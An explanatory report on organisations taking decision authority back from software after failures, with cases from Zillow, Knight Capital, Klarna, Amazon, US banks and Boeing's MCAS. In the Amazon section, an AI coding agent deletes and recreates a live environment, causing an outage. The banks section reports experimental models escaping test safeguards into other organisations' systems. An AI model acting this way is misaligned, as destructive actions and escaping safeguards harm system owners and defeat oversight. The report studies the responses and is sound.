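# Rollbacks of automated decision authority after failures

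## What it means to take a decision back from a machine

An organization rolls back automated decision authority when it takes back some or all of the power to decide that it had given to a machine. The machine is usually an automated decision system, which is software that uses fixed rules or machine learning to make or strongly shape decisions about people, money or machines. Sometimes it is an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as changing code or answering customers. Rollbacks tend to follow failures. Well-known ones involved the home-buying business of the US property company Zillow, Boeing's flight-control software MCAS, and Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for raising welfare debts.

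How often rollbacks happen and what triggers them depend heavily on what counts as a rollback. A trigger is an event or pressure that precedes a rollback and helps cause it, such as a loss, a death, a court ruling or press coverage.

### Authority, capability and use

Decision authority is the power to make a decision take effect, which is different from the capability to work out what the decision should be. A program that predicts which welfare claims contain errors has a capability, but it has authority only if its output affects a claim without anyone else having to agree. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make this point about AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A developer can build an agent with the same model, tools and surroundings either to consult its user before every action or to run to the end alone. They also describe an agent that can do nothing except call a calculator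 but runs all day unsupervised. An organization can therefore withdraw authority from a system that has not become worse, or leave a lot of authority with one that performs badly.

Some evidence suggests that the authority people give a machine can differ from what it is capable of handling. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across new model releases, whereas improvements in capability alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic infers that users grant its models less latitude than the models could handle. However, the company is judging its own product, and the length of a stretch is a rough proxy for autonomy because a better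 model may finish the same job sooner.

Taking a decision back from a machine also differs from ceasing to use it. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila (2020), in *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance*, reviewed 55 studies of people and organizations that stopped using information systems. They sorted the outcomes into five forms: rejection before adoption, dropping a system soon after first trying it, quitting after long use, a temporary stop, and replacement by another system. The list is useful, but none of the five forms covers an office that removes all of its software's power to act and still has staff read its output on each case. That office has returned the decision to a person while using the software as heavily as before.

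### The steps of delegation

Engineers have long graded how much authority they give machines. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea work. In *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the scale runs from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without any human intervention. Four steps account for nearly all of the difference in authority.

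At the lowest level of authority, the machine advises. It may show every option, a shortlist or a single recommendation, but a person decides. At the next level, the machine prepares an action and carries it out only if a person approves. Above that, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest level, the machine acts alone. The FAA divides this level into four, which differ mainly in what the system reports to people afterwards.

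The move from requiring a clerk's approval to giving the clerk a veto is probably the one that matters most, though it looks small on paper. When the clerk is ill or busy, an action that would have waited for approval now goes ahead.

Human approval can also become a formality. If software proposes 400 decisions to one clerk in an eight-hour day, the clerk has an average of 72 seconds for each, assuming no breaks. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents whose users do little except approve. A clerk in that position has formal authority over decisions that the software mostly makes in practice.

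One system can operate at several levels of automation at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats automation as a choice of which functions to automate and how far to automate each one. For example, an agent may handle routine matters on its own but need a person's approval before it spends money. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to let automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option.

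People often climb these steps gradually. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users switched off all approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. That looks like a shift from approval towards something close to a veto, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. An organization that rolls back a machine's authority goes down the same steps, usually all at once.

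### Four forms of rollback, and what falls outside them

A hypothetical benefits office pays housing support to 40,000 households. Every night, its software compares the income each household declared with employers' payroll reports. If the reported income is over the limit, the software stops the next payment and sends a letter. A clerk looks at the case only if the household appeals, and then decides whether to restart payments. In months with five weekly paydays, the software treats the extra pay as a raise and stops payments to 900 households that still qualify.

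If the office only corrects the calculation, it has made a repair, which fixes a failed system without reducing its authority. A rollback changes who or what can stop a payment, and it comes in four forms. A shutdown ends the system's use permanently. A suspension stops its use for a time and leaves open whether it will return. Narrowing keeps the system running but limits what it may do, when, or how much. Restored approval also keeps it running, but a person must approve its decisions before they take effect.

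| Response | What the office does | Who can stop a payment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Corrects the sums for months with five paydays | The software alone, for all 40,000 households |
| Shutdown | Removes the software permanently | Clerks, who compare the records themselves |
| Suspension | Switches the software off until an audit ends | Clerks for now; the director will decide whether the software returns |
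| Narrowing | Bars the software from cases with weekly pay | The software for households paid monthly, clerks for the rest |
| Restored approval | Sends every proposed stop to a clerk | A clerk, acting on the software's proposal |

Some responses fit less neatly. If clerks get ten days to cancel each payment stop before it takes effect, the software goes from acting alone to acting unless vetoed. This is best described as narrowing, because it limits when the software may act. If the software only shows clerks the mismatched incomes and proposes nothing, the change goes further than restored approval but belongs with it, because no payment stops until a person decides.

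Offices also combine responses. This one might suspend the software in March, correct the sums in April and let the software back in May with clerks approving each stop. That would be a suspension, a repair and a partial reinstatement. Reinstatement is the return of authority to a system after a rollback. A count of switched-off systems would include the software in April but not in June. Chappidi and Singh (2026) met this problem in *To Build or Not to Build* when they searched a public database of AI incidents for abandoned systems. They had to discard many candidates because the system had returned to use or had never really been withdrawn.

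Official texts tend not to separate repair from rollback. The European Commission's *Article 20* text of the EU's AI Act requires a provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". Bringing a system into conformity can be pure repair, while disabling it is a rollback, so a future tally of corrective actions under the article would show little about authority unless it counted them separately. The duty will start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. US guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to making the distinction. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* summarizes it as covering decisions to "supersede, bypass or deactivate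 AI systems or AI system components", and deactivating one component narrows the system.

Routine retirement of a system is not a rollback. If a vendor ends support and the office moves to a newer product that stops payments in the same way, no person has gained the authority to decide. Much the same is true if the office dismisses the vendor because of the failure and gives the same power to a competitor's program. The office still delegates as much as before, so the episode is closer to a repair than to a shutdown.

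Projects that an organization drops before launch also don't count as rollbacks, since the machine never had any authority to lose. Ending a pilot does count if its decisions applied to real people. Research often draws the line elsewhere. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) defines abandonment as a decision to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. Chappidi and Singh use "non-development" for proposed systems that an organization never builds, and "abandonment" for systems it stops building or using, before or after launch. Of the 91 abandonments they found in the incident database, 77 came after deployment. NIST's *Manage* likewise covers both stages in a single determination of whether a system's "development or deployment should proceed". Figures on abandonment therefore include some cases that are not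 rollbacks, and they leave out every system that kept running with less authority.

### Why "how often?" has several answers

A rollback rate needs a denominator, the total that the rollbacks are a share of. In a hypothetical example, 200 benefits offices run a total of 1,000 automated decision systems. Over three years, 50 of the systems have a recorded failure, and the offices roll back 15 of those 50. Those 15 systems belong to 12 offices.

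The reversal rate is then 1.5% of deployed systems (15 in 1,000), 30% of recorded failures (15 in 50), or 6% of organizations (12 in 200). All three are correct answers to "how often does delegation reverse?", though the largest is twenty times the smallest. An official who wonders whether a new system will last wants the share of deployed systems, while someone whose payment has just stopped by mistake would care more about the share of failures that lead to a reversal.

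The share of organizations that have had a rollback can also mislead, because it grows with the number of systems each one runs. If every system independently has a 1.5% chance of a rollback over the period, an organization with *n* systems has a 1 − 0.985ⁿ chance of at least one. That is about 7% for five systems and 53% for fifty. A survey of large companies could therefore find that most had reversed some delegation, even though nearly all of their systems had no rollback.

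The rollback rate also depends on the period measured. A rate of 1.5% over three years is roughly half a percent a year, and a system that went live last month has had little time to fail. If suspensions are included, the count can cover every rollback in the period or only those still in place at the end.

Chappidi and Singh's database search shows how much a published rate depends on such choices. They found 91 abandonments in 2,109 entries, a little over 4%. The entries are recorded incidents and controversies, so the figure doesn't measure the share of deployed systems that get withdrawn. The 91 also exclude systems that organizations merely updated or later reinstated. Counting every rollback in the same entries would probably give a higher figure, but we can't tell from the 4% how much higher.

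### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Nobody has a full list of failures or rollbacks. Outsiders learn of a failure when someone complains, sues or talks to a journalist, and a benefits system that pays people too much may go for years without a complaint. Rollbacks can also go unreported, because a manager who has a clerk approve the software's decisions again has little to gain by announcing it. Narrowing a system's authority and restoring human approval both leave the software visibly running, so these rollbacks are presumably the easiest to miss.

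These gaps can make a published rate too high or too low. In the earlier example, the public record shows 50 failures and 15 rollbacks, a rate of 30%. If another 50 systems failed without anyone outside the offices finding out, that record would stay the same, but the true rate would be 15% if the offices rolled back none of them and 55% if they quietly rolled back 40.

Selection also distorts which triggers appear most common, because a database built from reports of harm will mostly show harm as the reason for stopping. Chappidi and Singh judged that ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy, contributed to 81 of their 91 database cases. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organizations had abandoned and five more that they thought should have been. Ethical concerns came up in three of those 17 cases, and problems in the development process came up in 14.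 The survey is tiny, and many of its cases ended before launch, so the survey and database cases differ in more than publicity.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned, choosing among similar cases partly by how much public documentation existed. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40, but the researchers picked cases to learn about the process of abandonment, so the 60% does not estimate how often it happens. Relatively few of the owners had publicly explained their decision, and the researchers suspect that pressure from shareholders or financial projections played a part that public sources do not record.

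### What each kind of evidence can show

Well-documented single cases are the best source on the sequence of events. Court judgments, accident investigations and public inquiries can establish who held which power on which date, and sometimes what managers knew when they changed it, but they cannot show how often rollbacks happen. Studies that compare many cases can identify recurring triggers, but they inherit the biases of the records they use. Government inventories and company surveys come closest to providing the total number of systems needed to calculate a rollback rate. However, the organizations report on themselves, and an entry marked "retired" may refer to a system withdrawn after a scandal or one whose licence expired.

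Experiments are the cleanest test of cause. A researcher can show an algorithm's mistake to one group of people, withhold it from another, and measure who still relies on the algorithm afterwards. But the participants are mostly individuals with a small stake in a short task, and a government department with a signed contract and no spare clerks may behave differently. Theories of organizations deal with that setting directly and suggest why managers might keep a failing system too long or drop it too fast. The value of these theories depends on how well their predictions match the cases and the counts.

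## Companies that withdrew authority from pricing algorithms, chatbots and AI agents

Companies rarely have to explain publicly why they took a decision back from software, but Zillow did, because it was a listed company with a nine-figure loss to report and some of its shareholders then sued. The record on Zillow Offers, its home-buying service, is therefore unusually full. The popular summary, that an algorithm failed and the company switched it off, omits most of that record.

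### How a price estimate became a cash offer

Zillow runs several US property websites and has published free estimates of home values, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it also began buying homes through what the industry calls iBuying, short for instant buying. An iBuyer makes a homeowner a quick cash offer, does light repairs and resells the house, ideally within months. The owner avoids viewings but, according to WFDD, usually accepts a bit less than the house might otherwise fetch.

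The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) summarizes shareholders' claims that Zillow originally set its offers by combining an algorithm's price with the judgment of specialist pricing analysts. In February 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that the Zestimate would be the initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities. Claims Journal (2021) put the number of eligible properties at over 500,000. The software could now set the opening price by itself, but if an owner accepted, Zillow sent an inspector to check its information on the house before paying. Fortune (2021) also reported that the company had people confirm details before it paid.

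Zillow supported the change by citing a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market, meaning that half of its estimates were within 1.9% of the sale price. That is $7,600 on a $400,000 home, roughly the average that Zillow was selling in late 2021. But Zillow Offers had a harder task. A home on the market already has an asking price to inform the estimate, whereas an owner who asks Zillow for an offer often hasn't listed yet. The figure also applies to a home's current value. To make money, Zillow had to predict what the home would sell for after the purchase, the repairs and the wait for a buyer. Management expected this to take three to six months, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire.

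Even the measured accuracy may have been overstated. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which people rely on published machine prices, so sale prices move towards the estimates. An algorithm that learns from those sales then becomes overconfident. The study draws on Zillow's data and notes that the Zestimate's confidence dropped abruptly in June 2021, when Zillow announced a major update. The drop may be a sign of earlier overconfidence, but we can't determine from a model of the whole market how much of Zillow's own loss came from it.

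### Why the months and the volume mattered

Zillow meant to earn a small, steady margin on many houses. Its target was to stay within 2% of break-even, or $8,000 either way on a $400,000 home.

A forecast can miss that band even if prices don't fall. Suppose local prices are rising by 1.5% a month and the software extends that trend for four months, projecting a resale price about 6% above today's. A company that trusts the projection might pay 5% over the current value and still expect a profit. If prices stay flat instead, the company loses $20,000 on a $400,000 house, before repairs and interest.

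Zillow (2021) told analysts on its 2 November earnings call that the return on each home had been 5.76% in the second quarter and would probably be between minus 5% and minus 7% in the fourth. An analyst pointed out that the usual indices still showed prices rising. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, replied that the forecasts had lagged behind the rapid rises earlier in the year, and that the rate of increase had then slowed sharply.

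Buying at high volume made this kind of mistake more dangerous. Errors about individual houses, such as a damp basement that the software can't detect, partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but an error about where prices are heading affects every house the company buys in the same months. Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021, according to WFDD. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company's borrowings under its credit facilities rose from $987 million to $2.67 billion in three months. Zillow had previously spent most of such borrowing on homes.

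Even the errors on single houses may not have cancelled out fully. If the software offers $390,000 for one of two identical-looking houses worth $400,000 each, and $410,000 for the other, its average error is zero, but the second owner is more likely to accept. Bill Wheaton, a housing economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the related point to WFDD that owners know their homes' hidden faults and Zillow doesn't, so the people who choose to sell this way tend to have houses that are hard to sell. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it, according to the shareholder letter as reported in Swanson's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down*, so these selection effects could have been large.

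### From pause to shutdown in fifteen days

On 18 October 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would sign no new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog of renovations and closings in an economy short of labour and supplies, and did not mention bad prices. The suspension was only partial, because Zillow still had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to.

After the suspension, Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November that it would wind the service down over several quarters and cut about 25% of its workforce of more than 6,400, or around 1,600 jobs. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, primarily on homes it had yet to take over, because it still had to honour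 offers made before the suspension.

The second estimate was far too pessimistic. In its February 2022 shareholder letter, Zillow (2022) reported fourth-quarter write-downs of $93 million. It put the total for the two quarters at $405 million, although $304 million and $93 million add up to $397 million. Houses had sold faster and for more than management had expected three months earlier.

| Fourth quarter of 2021 | What Zillow expected | What happened |
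|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | About 5,000 | 8,353 |
| Write-downs | $240 million to $265 million | $93 million |
| Adjusted loss of the homes business, before interest, tax and some other costs | $330 million to $365 million | $206 million |
| Average return per home, before interest | −5% to −7% | −6.2% |

The managers running the wind-down were also wrong about write-downs, by at least $147 million, this time in the other direction. Their error supports their complaint that house prices had become hard to forecast. The $304 million write-down was likewise an estimate, based on future selling prices. The homes business lost more than either write-down in 2021, $881 million before tax, including interest, staff and the cost of shutting it down.

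Shareholders and employees bore most of the harm. Zillow's share price fell 11% in the regular session on 2 November and another 8% in late trading, ZDNet reported. Homeowners who sold to Zillow that summer probably benefited. The company made most of the loss-making purchases between July and September and had abandoned the business by early November, which was a short delay for a large organization.

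### Whether the algorithm was to blame

Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, gave the popular account some support when he said, as quoted by Inman, that Zillow had been unable to predict prices "to a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business to be in". But later on the same call, an analyst asked what had changed since the previous quarter, when Barton had sounded more committed than ever. Barton answered that Zillow could solve its operational problems, and its forecasting problems in most markets, but not the problem of how much capital it would have to raise and put at risk.

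Barton argued that Zillow Offers could be consistently profitable only at a much larger size. Managers had now seen price swings that they had modeled as nearly impossible, and he thought it would be naive to assume that such swings wouldn't recur. When they modeled a larger business with these swings, they found a high likelihood that Zillow Offers would at some point endanger the whole company. A forecasting error therefore triggered the decision, but Zillow chose a shutdown over a repair because of the capital at risk. Barton was explaining a loss that had happened under his leadership, which gave him a reason to emphasize the risk of operating at scale rather than Zillow's overpayment for homes.

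The renovation backlog, the official reason for the October pause, was real but explains less. It pushed sales into the next quarter and lengthened the period over which Zillow had to forecast. But a shortage of builders doesn't by itself make a company pay too much for a house, and a company whose only problem is a backlog can wait for it to clear. The shareholders allege that Zillow caused part of the backlog by cutting the scope of renovation jobs and the rates it paid, after which many contractors took on less work or none.

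Zillow had fallen behind its competitors by early 2021 and had told investors that it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. Zillow's shareholders mainly allege that purchasing managers added as much as 7% to the algorithm's prices under "Project Ketchup", which managers had launched to catch up. They say that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter and that Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand. In a heading of their complaint, which the law firm KTMC has published, the shareholders allege that the defendants had decided their model was underpricing homes.

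If that is right, people had already taken some authority back from the algorithm before the shutdown, and they used it to pay more. A 7% addition to a $400,000 offer is $28,000, which is more than the average loss of $24,738 on each home Zillow sold in the fourth quarter. The comparison is rough, since 7% was the maximum and the average addition may have been much smaller. These are also still allegations. The 2024 order allowed the shareholders to sue as a group but didn't decide who was right. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reported that an appeals court upheld the order, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date. Parker's remarks on the call partly fit the allegations. He said management had decided to speed up its purchases when its forecasting process wasn't keeping up with rising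 prices.

Zillow's competitors offer the best test, because they priced homes with similar methods in the same market. They did not join the October pause, according to HousingWire, and Fortune (2023) describes Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, and RedfinNow, a smaller one, as still buying in late 2021. The Real Deal's *Opendoor loses $400M as home sales tank* (2023) reports that Opendoor made an average profit of $16,000 on each home it sold in the fourth quarter of 2021. Zillow lost nearly $25,000 per home that quarter. The two companies may calculate these figures differently, but that probably doesn't explain a $40,000 gap. Zillow's loss must have come partly from how it set its own prices that summer, since neither the housing market nor the general difficulty of pricing homes by machine is enough to explain it.

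A year later, mortgage rates rose, the market weakened, and Opendoor had a net loss of $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, mostly because the homes it held had fallen in value (Inman, 2023). This was nearly three times Zillow's net loss in the quarter before its exit. Opendoor still bought 34,962 homes in 2022, only about 5% fewer than in 2021. Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) shows purchases up 149% on the year before. Redfin, by contrast, closed RedfinNow in November 2022.

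Whether a company has another business to fall back on may predict whether it stops buying homes, but the size of its loss does not. Opendoor had little else, so ending its home-buying would have meant close to ending the company. Zillow's websites and advertising earned $130 million before tax in the same quarter that its homes business lost $422 million, and Barton told analysts that this strong core business made his company's calculation different. Redfin, which also stopped buying homes, had its estate agency. All three companies fit the pattern, but they are too few to prove it.

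Zillow stopped using forecasts to buy homes with its own money, but it kept the software. Barton said the company would go on refining the Zestimate, which remained the main attraction of its websites. In July 2022, Zillow agreed to a partnership that lets sellers on Zillow request an offer from Opendoor, which was still willing to take the risk of buying homes.

### Knight Capital kept trading by machine

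A much faster failure led to a smaller change at Knight Capital, a US brokerage that traded shares largely by computer. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new order-routing code on seven of its eight servers before the market opened on 1 August 2012. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight no longer used. The new orders carried a signal that had once switched that function on. The function should have stopped sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but Knight had years earlier moved the code that kept count.

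In about 45 minutes, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff at first made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight stopped the faulty router that morning but continued automated trading. The SEC fined it $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to have automatic controls on their orders, including limits that block orders above a set amount of capital. The SEC also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review those controls. In this report's terms, the response was a repair, with some narrowing through tighter limits on how much the software could commit. Knight's shareholders bore the loss. Within a week, outside investors put in $400 million for most of the company,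 and in 2013 Knight merged with Getco, which also specialized in high-speed automated trading.

Knight kept automated trading partly because people could not have taken over the work. A clerk can approve a house purchase but not thousands of share orders a second, and every large competitor also used machines. A limit on total orders would also have stopped most of Knight's loss at little cost on a normal day, whereas a comparable limit on Zillow's purchases would have kept that business too small, in management's view, to make money.

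### Klarna, Verizon and the Commonwealth Bank

Customer-service chatbot failures are usually less noticeable. A bad answer wastes a customer's time and patience, and the company may notice only when enough customers complain or leave. This makes a rollback's trigger harder to identify and date.

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer-service agent built on OpenAI's technology and announced that it could do the work of 700 full-time staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that some customers preferred to talk to a person, and the company brought people back into the service. But according to LexisNexis' *Business leaders agree AI is the future*, Siemiatkowski later said the AI was doing the work of about 850 human agents. He described it as reliable on simple tasks, with more complex issues going quickly to people, and Klarna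 was already building a second version.

This is narrowing, because the AI lost the power to handle some kinds of conversation to the end, even though it went on to handle more conversations in total. This can happen if the company grows or the AI gets better at the simple cases it keeps. The 850 is Klarna's own estimate, and without the total number of enquiries we can't tell whether the AI's share of the work rose or fell. The reversal came a little over a year after the launch. Until then, customers who wanted a person and couldn't get one were worse off, as were the workers Klarna had decided it no longer needed.

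Verizon, the US telecommunications company, also planned to rely more on its human agents in 2026, after trying to delegate calls to AI. Ivan Berg, who leads its AI work on service for business customers, estimated that 40% of consumers like the idea of talking to a human and are frustrated when they can't. Verizon continues to use AI to screen callers, gather information about them and send them to a person or to self-service, so AI still determines who gets to speak to a human.

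The Commonwealth Bank of Australia kept its AI voice bot but reversed the job cuts that followed its introduction. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing the bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union argued that calls were increasing, that the bank was offering overtime and that team leaders were answering phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and offered to let the 45 employees stay.

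News coverage often groups this case with Klarna's as an example of a company retreating from AI, but the bank announced no reduction in what the bot was allowed to do. Under this report's definitions, it is a reversed staffing decision, and would count as narrowing only if the bank also moved some of the bot's calls back to people. The trigger is clearer than in Klarna's case because a union with access to the staff could contradict the bank's figures within weeks. The employees faced uncertainty in the meantime. If they had been scattered contractors with no union, the public might never have heard of the case.

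### Amazon and the disputed sign-off rule

AI agents that change software or computer systems can do damage faster than chatbots can, and companies tend to disagree with outsiders about whether the agent was at fault. Amazon has had two such disputes.

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. Kiro requests authorization before acting by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company described the event as extremely limited, saying it affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland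 China.

Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including a mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems. This appears to restore human approval, even if Amazon would call it a repair to its access controls. If an agent inherits the permissions of the engineer who runs it, a mistake in those permissions also gives the agent the wrong amount of authority. Any losses fell on AWS customers in the affected region. Amazon had made the change by the time the story broke, about two months after the incident.

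The second dispute followed problems on Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or reach their accounts, and more than 22,000 reported an issue on the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The *Financial Times* then obtained internal documents that mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with generative AI among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had reportedly written to staff that a weekly meeting would in part introduce new safeguards. One was that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

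That would be a clear case of a company restoring human approval a few days after a failure. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as in force and pointed out that Amazon had always had code reviews, but a special approval for AI output was new. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* also treated the extra reviews as fact and drew lessons from them for other companies.

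Amazon denied nearly all of this account. It told Rogelberg that the meeting was a regular weekly operations review and that AWS was not involved in the incidents. It said that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

The Decoder's article summarizes the *Financial Times* report, and Wharton's commentary describes the same internal documents, so neither provides independent evidence. The leaked email is decent evidence that a senior manager intended such a rule, but weaker evidence that the rule took effect, and Amazon's denial is specific. Managers may have proposed the rule and then dropped it, or applied something narrower to a few teams. A count of rollbacks should list this case as disputed until someone produces the policy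 itself.

According to Wharton, Amazon attributed the one AI-related incident to an engineer who acted on bad advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. On that account, the agent only gave advice and had no decision authority. A second engineer's approval might still have caught the mistake, but it would have been a check on the first engineer as much as on the agent. The incident prevented shoppers from placing orders and lost Amazon those sales.

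### Banks that acted on other companies' failures

In November 2026, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were restricting the AI agents they had built for their own use. Four people familiar with the matter said banks were limiting what the agents could reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Some of these sources said banks were giving agents fewer credentials, keeping passwords and records out of their reach, separating test environments from daily operations, and limiting how long an agent could work without stopping. One source mentioned backup plans for keeping operations running if a bank had to shut an agent down.

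The banks narrowed their AI systems' authority in response to a failure elsewhere. Experimental OpenAI models had escaped their testing safeguards and gained access to systems at OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations. Several banks then set up internal teams to examine their own systems, and one source described a chilling effect on the banks' adoption of the newest models. Reuters was covering the OpenAI incidents by late July, about four months before the tighter controls became public, though individual banks may have acted much sooner. The technology companies whose systems the models had entered bore the losses.

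Nothing in this account shows that any of the banks acted on a failure of its own. Some may have, since a bank has good reason to keep a near miss to itself and point to a famous incident at another company. The sources are anonymous and describe the banks as a group, so readers can't match a particular restriction to a particular event. If the account is right, a rate based only on how often organizations respond to their own recorded failures would exclude these rollbacks.

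Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that banks including JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were also rushing to contain the risk from AI agents they had not vetted, which were getting into US customers' accounts. Blocking those agents is not a rollback, because the banks had never given them any authority.

AI developers have also restricted their own systems. In October 2026, Anthropic withdrew live internet access from internal evaluations of its models.

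## Aircraft and trains: authority narrowed, withdrawn and restored

The records of fatal aircraft and train accidents show in unusual detail which powers an automated system lost and how it regained them. Investigators publish what they find, and an aircraft maker or a railway usually needs a regulator's agreement to switch the system back on, whereas a bank can restrict its own AI agent without telling anyone.

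### How one sensor could push an aircraft's nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and mounted them higher and farther forward. According to FAA (2020), this would have made the control column too easy to pull back in a few unusual situations, such as when the aircraft is close to a stall. US rules require the column to feel heavier in those situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to meet them.

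MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle determines whether the aircraft tends to pitch up or down. Pilots can adjust this angle with electric trim switches, but they mostly control the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer that moves with the control column. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer to bring the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder on the column, as the rule required.

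The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. At its normal rate of 0.27 degrees per second, a full movement took a little over nine seconds. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, the faulty sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

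Pilots responded by using the trim switches to raise the nose. This stopped MCAS, but releasing the switches reset it. If the false reading continued, MCAS began another nose-down movement five seconds after the release. Each movement added a fixed amount to the stabilizer's current position. If MCAS moved the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reversed only 1.5, for example, the stabilizer would be four degrees out of position after four rounds. Lion Air's flight recorder showed more than 20 rounds.

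The elevator can offset a small error in the stabilizer's position but not a large one. After enough uncorrected stabilizer movements, the pilots could no longer raise the nose by pulling the column back.

The crew could stop MCAS completely with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. In terms of the steps of delegation, MCAS acted unless a person vetoed it. But the trim switches stopped it for only five seconds, and to stop it permanently, pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several other warnings.

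### How MCAS gained authority during development

Boeing originally designed a much weaker system, according to the Indonesian accident report and a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. This first version was meant for steep, high-speed turns. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most about 0.6 degrees.

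In 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near stalls at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. It raised the maximum size of a single stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit, because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed. It also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow stall doesn't produce high g-forces. This left one sensor able to trigger the system.

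The people meant to check MCAS knew little about these changes. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA certification engineers examined the system in detail only after the first crash. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Most pilots had therefore never heard of the function, although they could override it.

### A new procedure, then a grounding

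Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that required crews to follow a revised procedure, including use of the cutout switches, if the stabilizer moved on its own. The agency also told Boeing to work on the software. The directive reminded pilots that they could override MCAS, but it did not fix the system or reduce its authority in the meantime.

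The FAA had some reason to think this would be enough, because the same aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could handle it. But one success is weak evidence about average crews, and the Indonesian investigators found that a third pilot had been riding in the cockpit on that flight. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the unrepaired fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to an analysis the House committee later disclosed.

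Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the cutout switches but then couldn't turn the manual trim wheel. The electric trim later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

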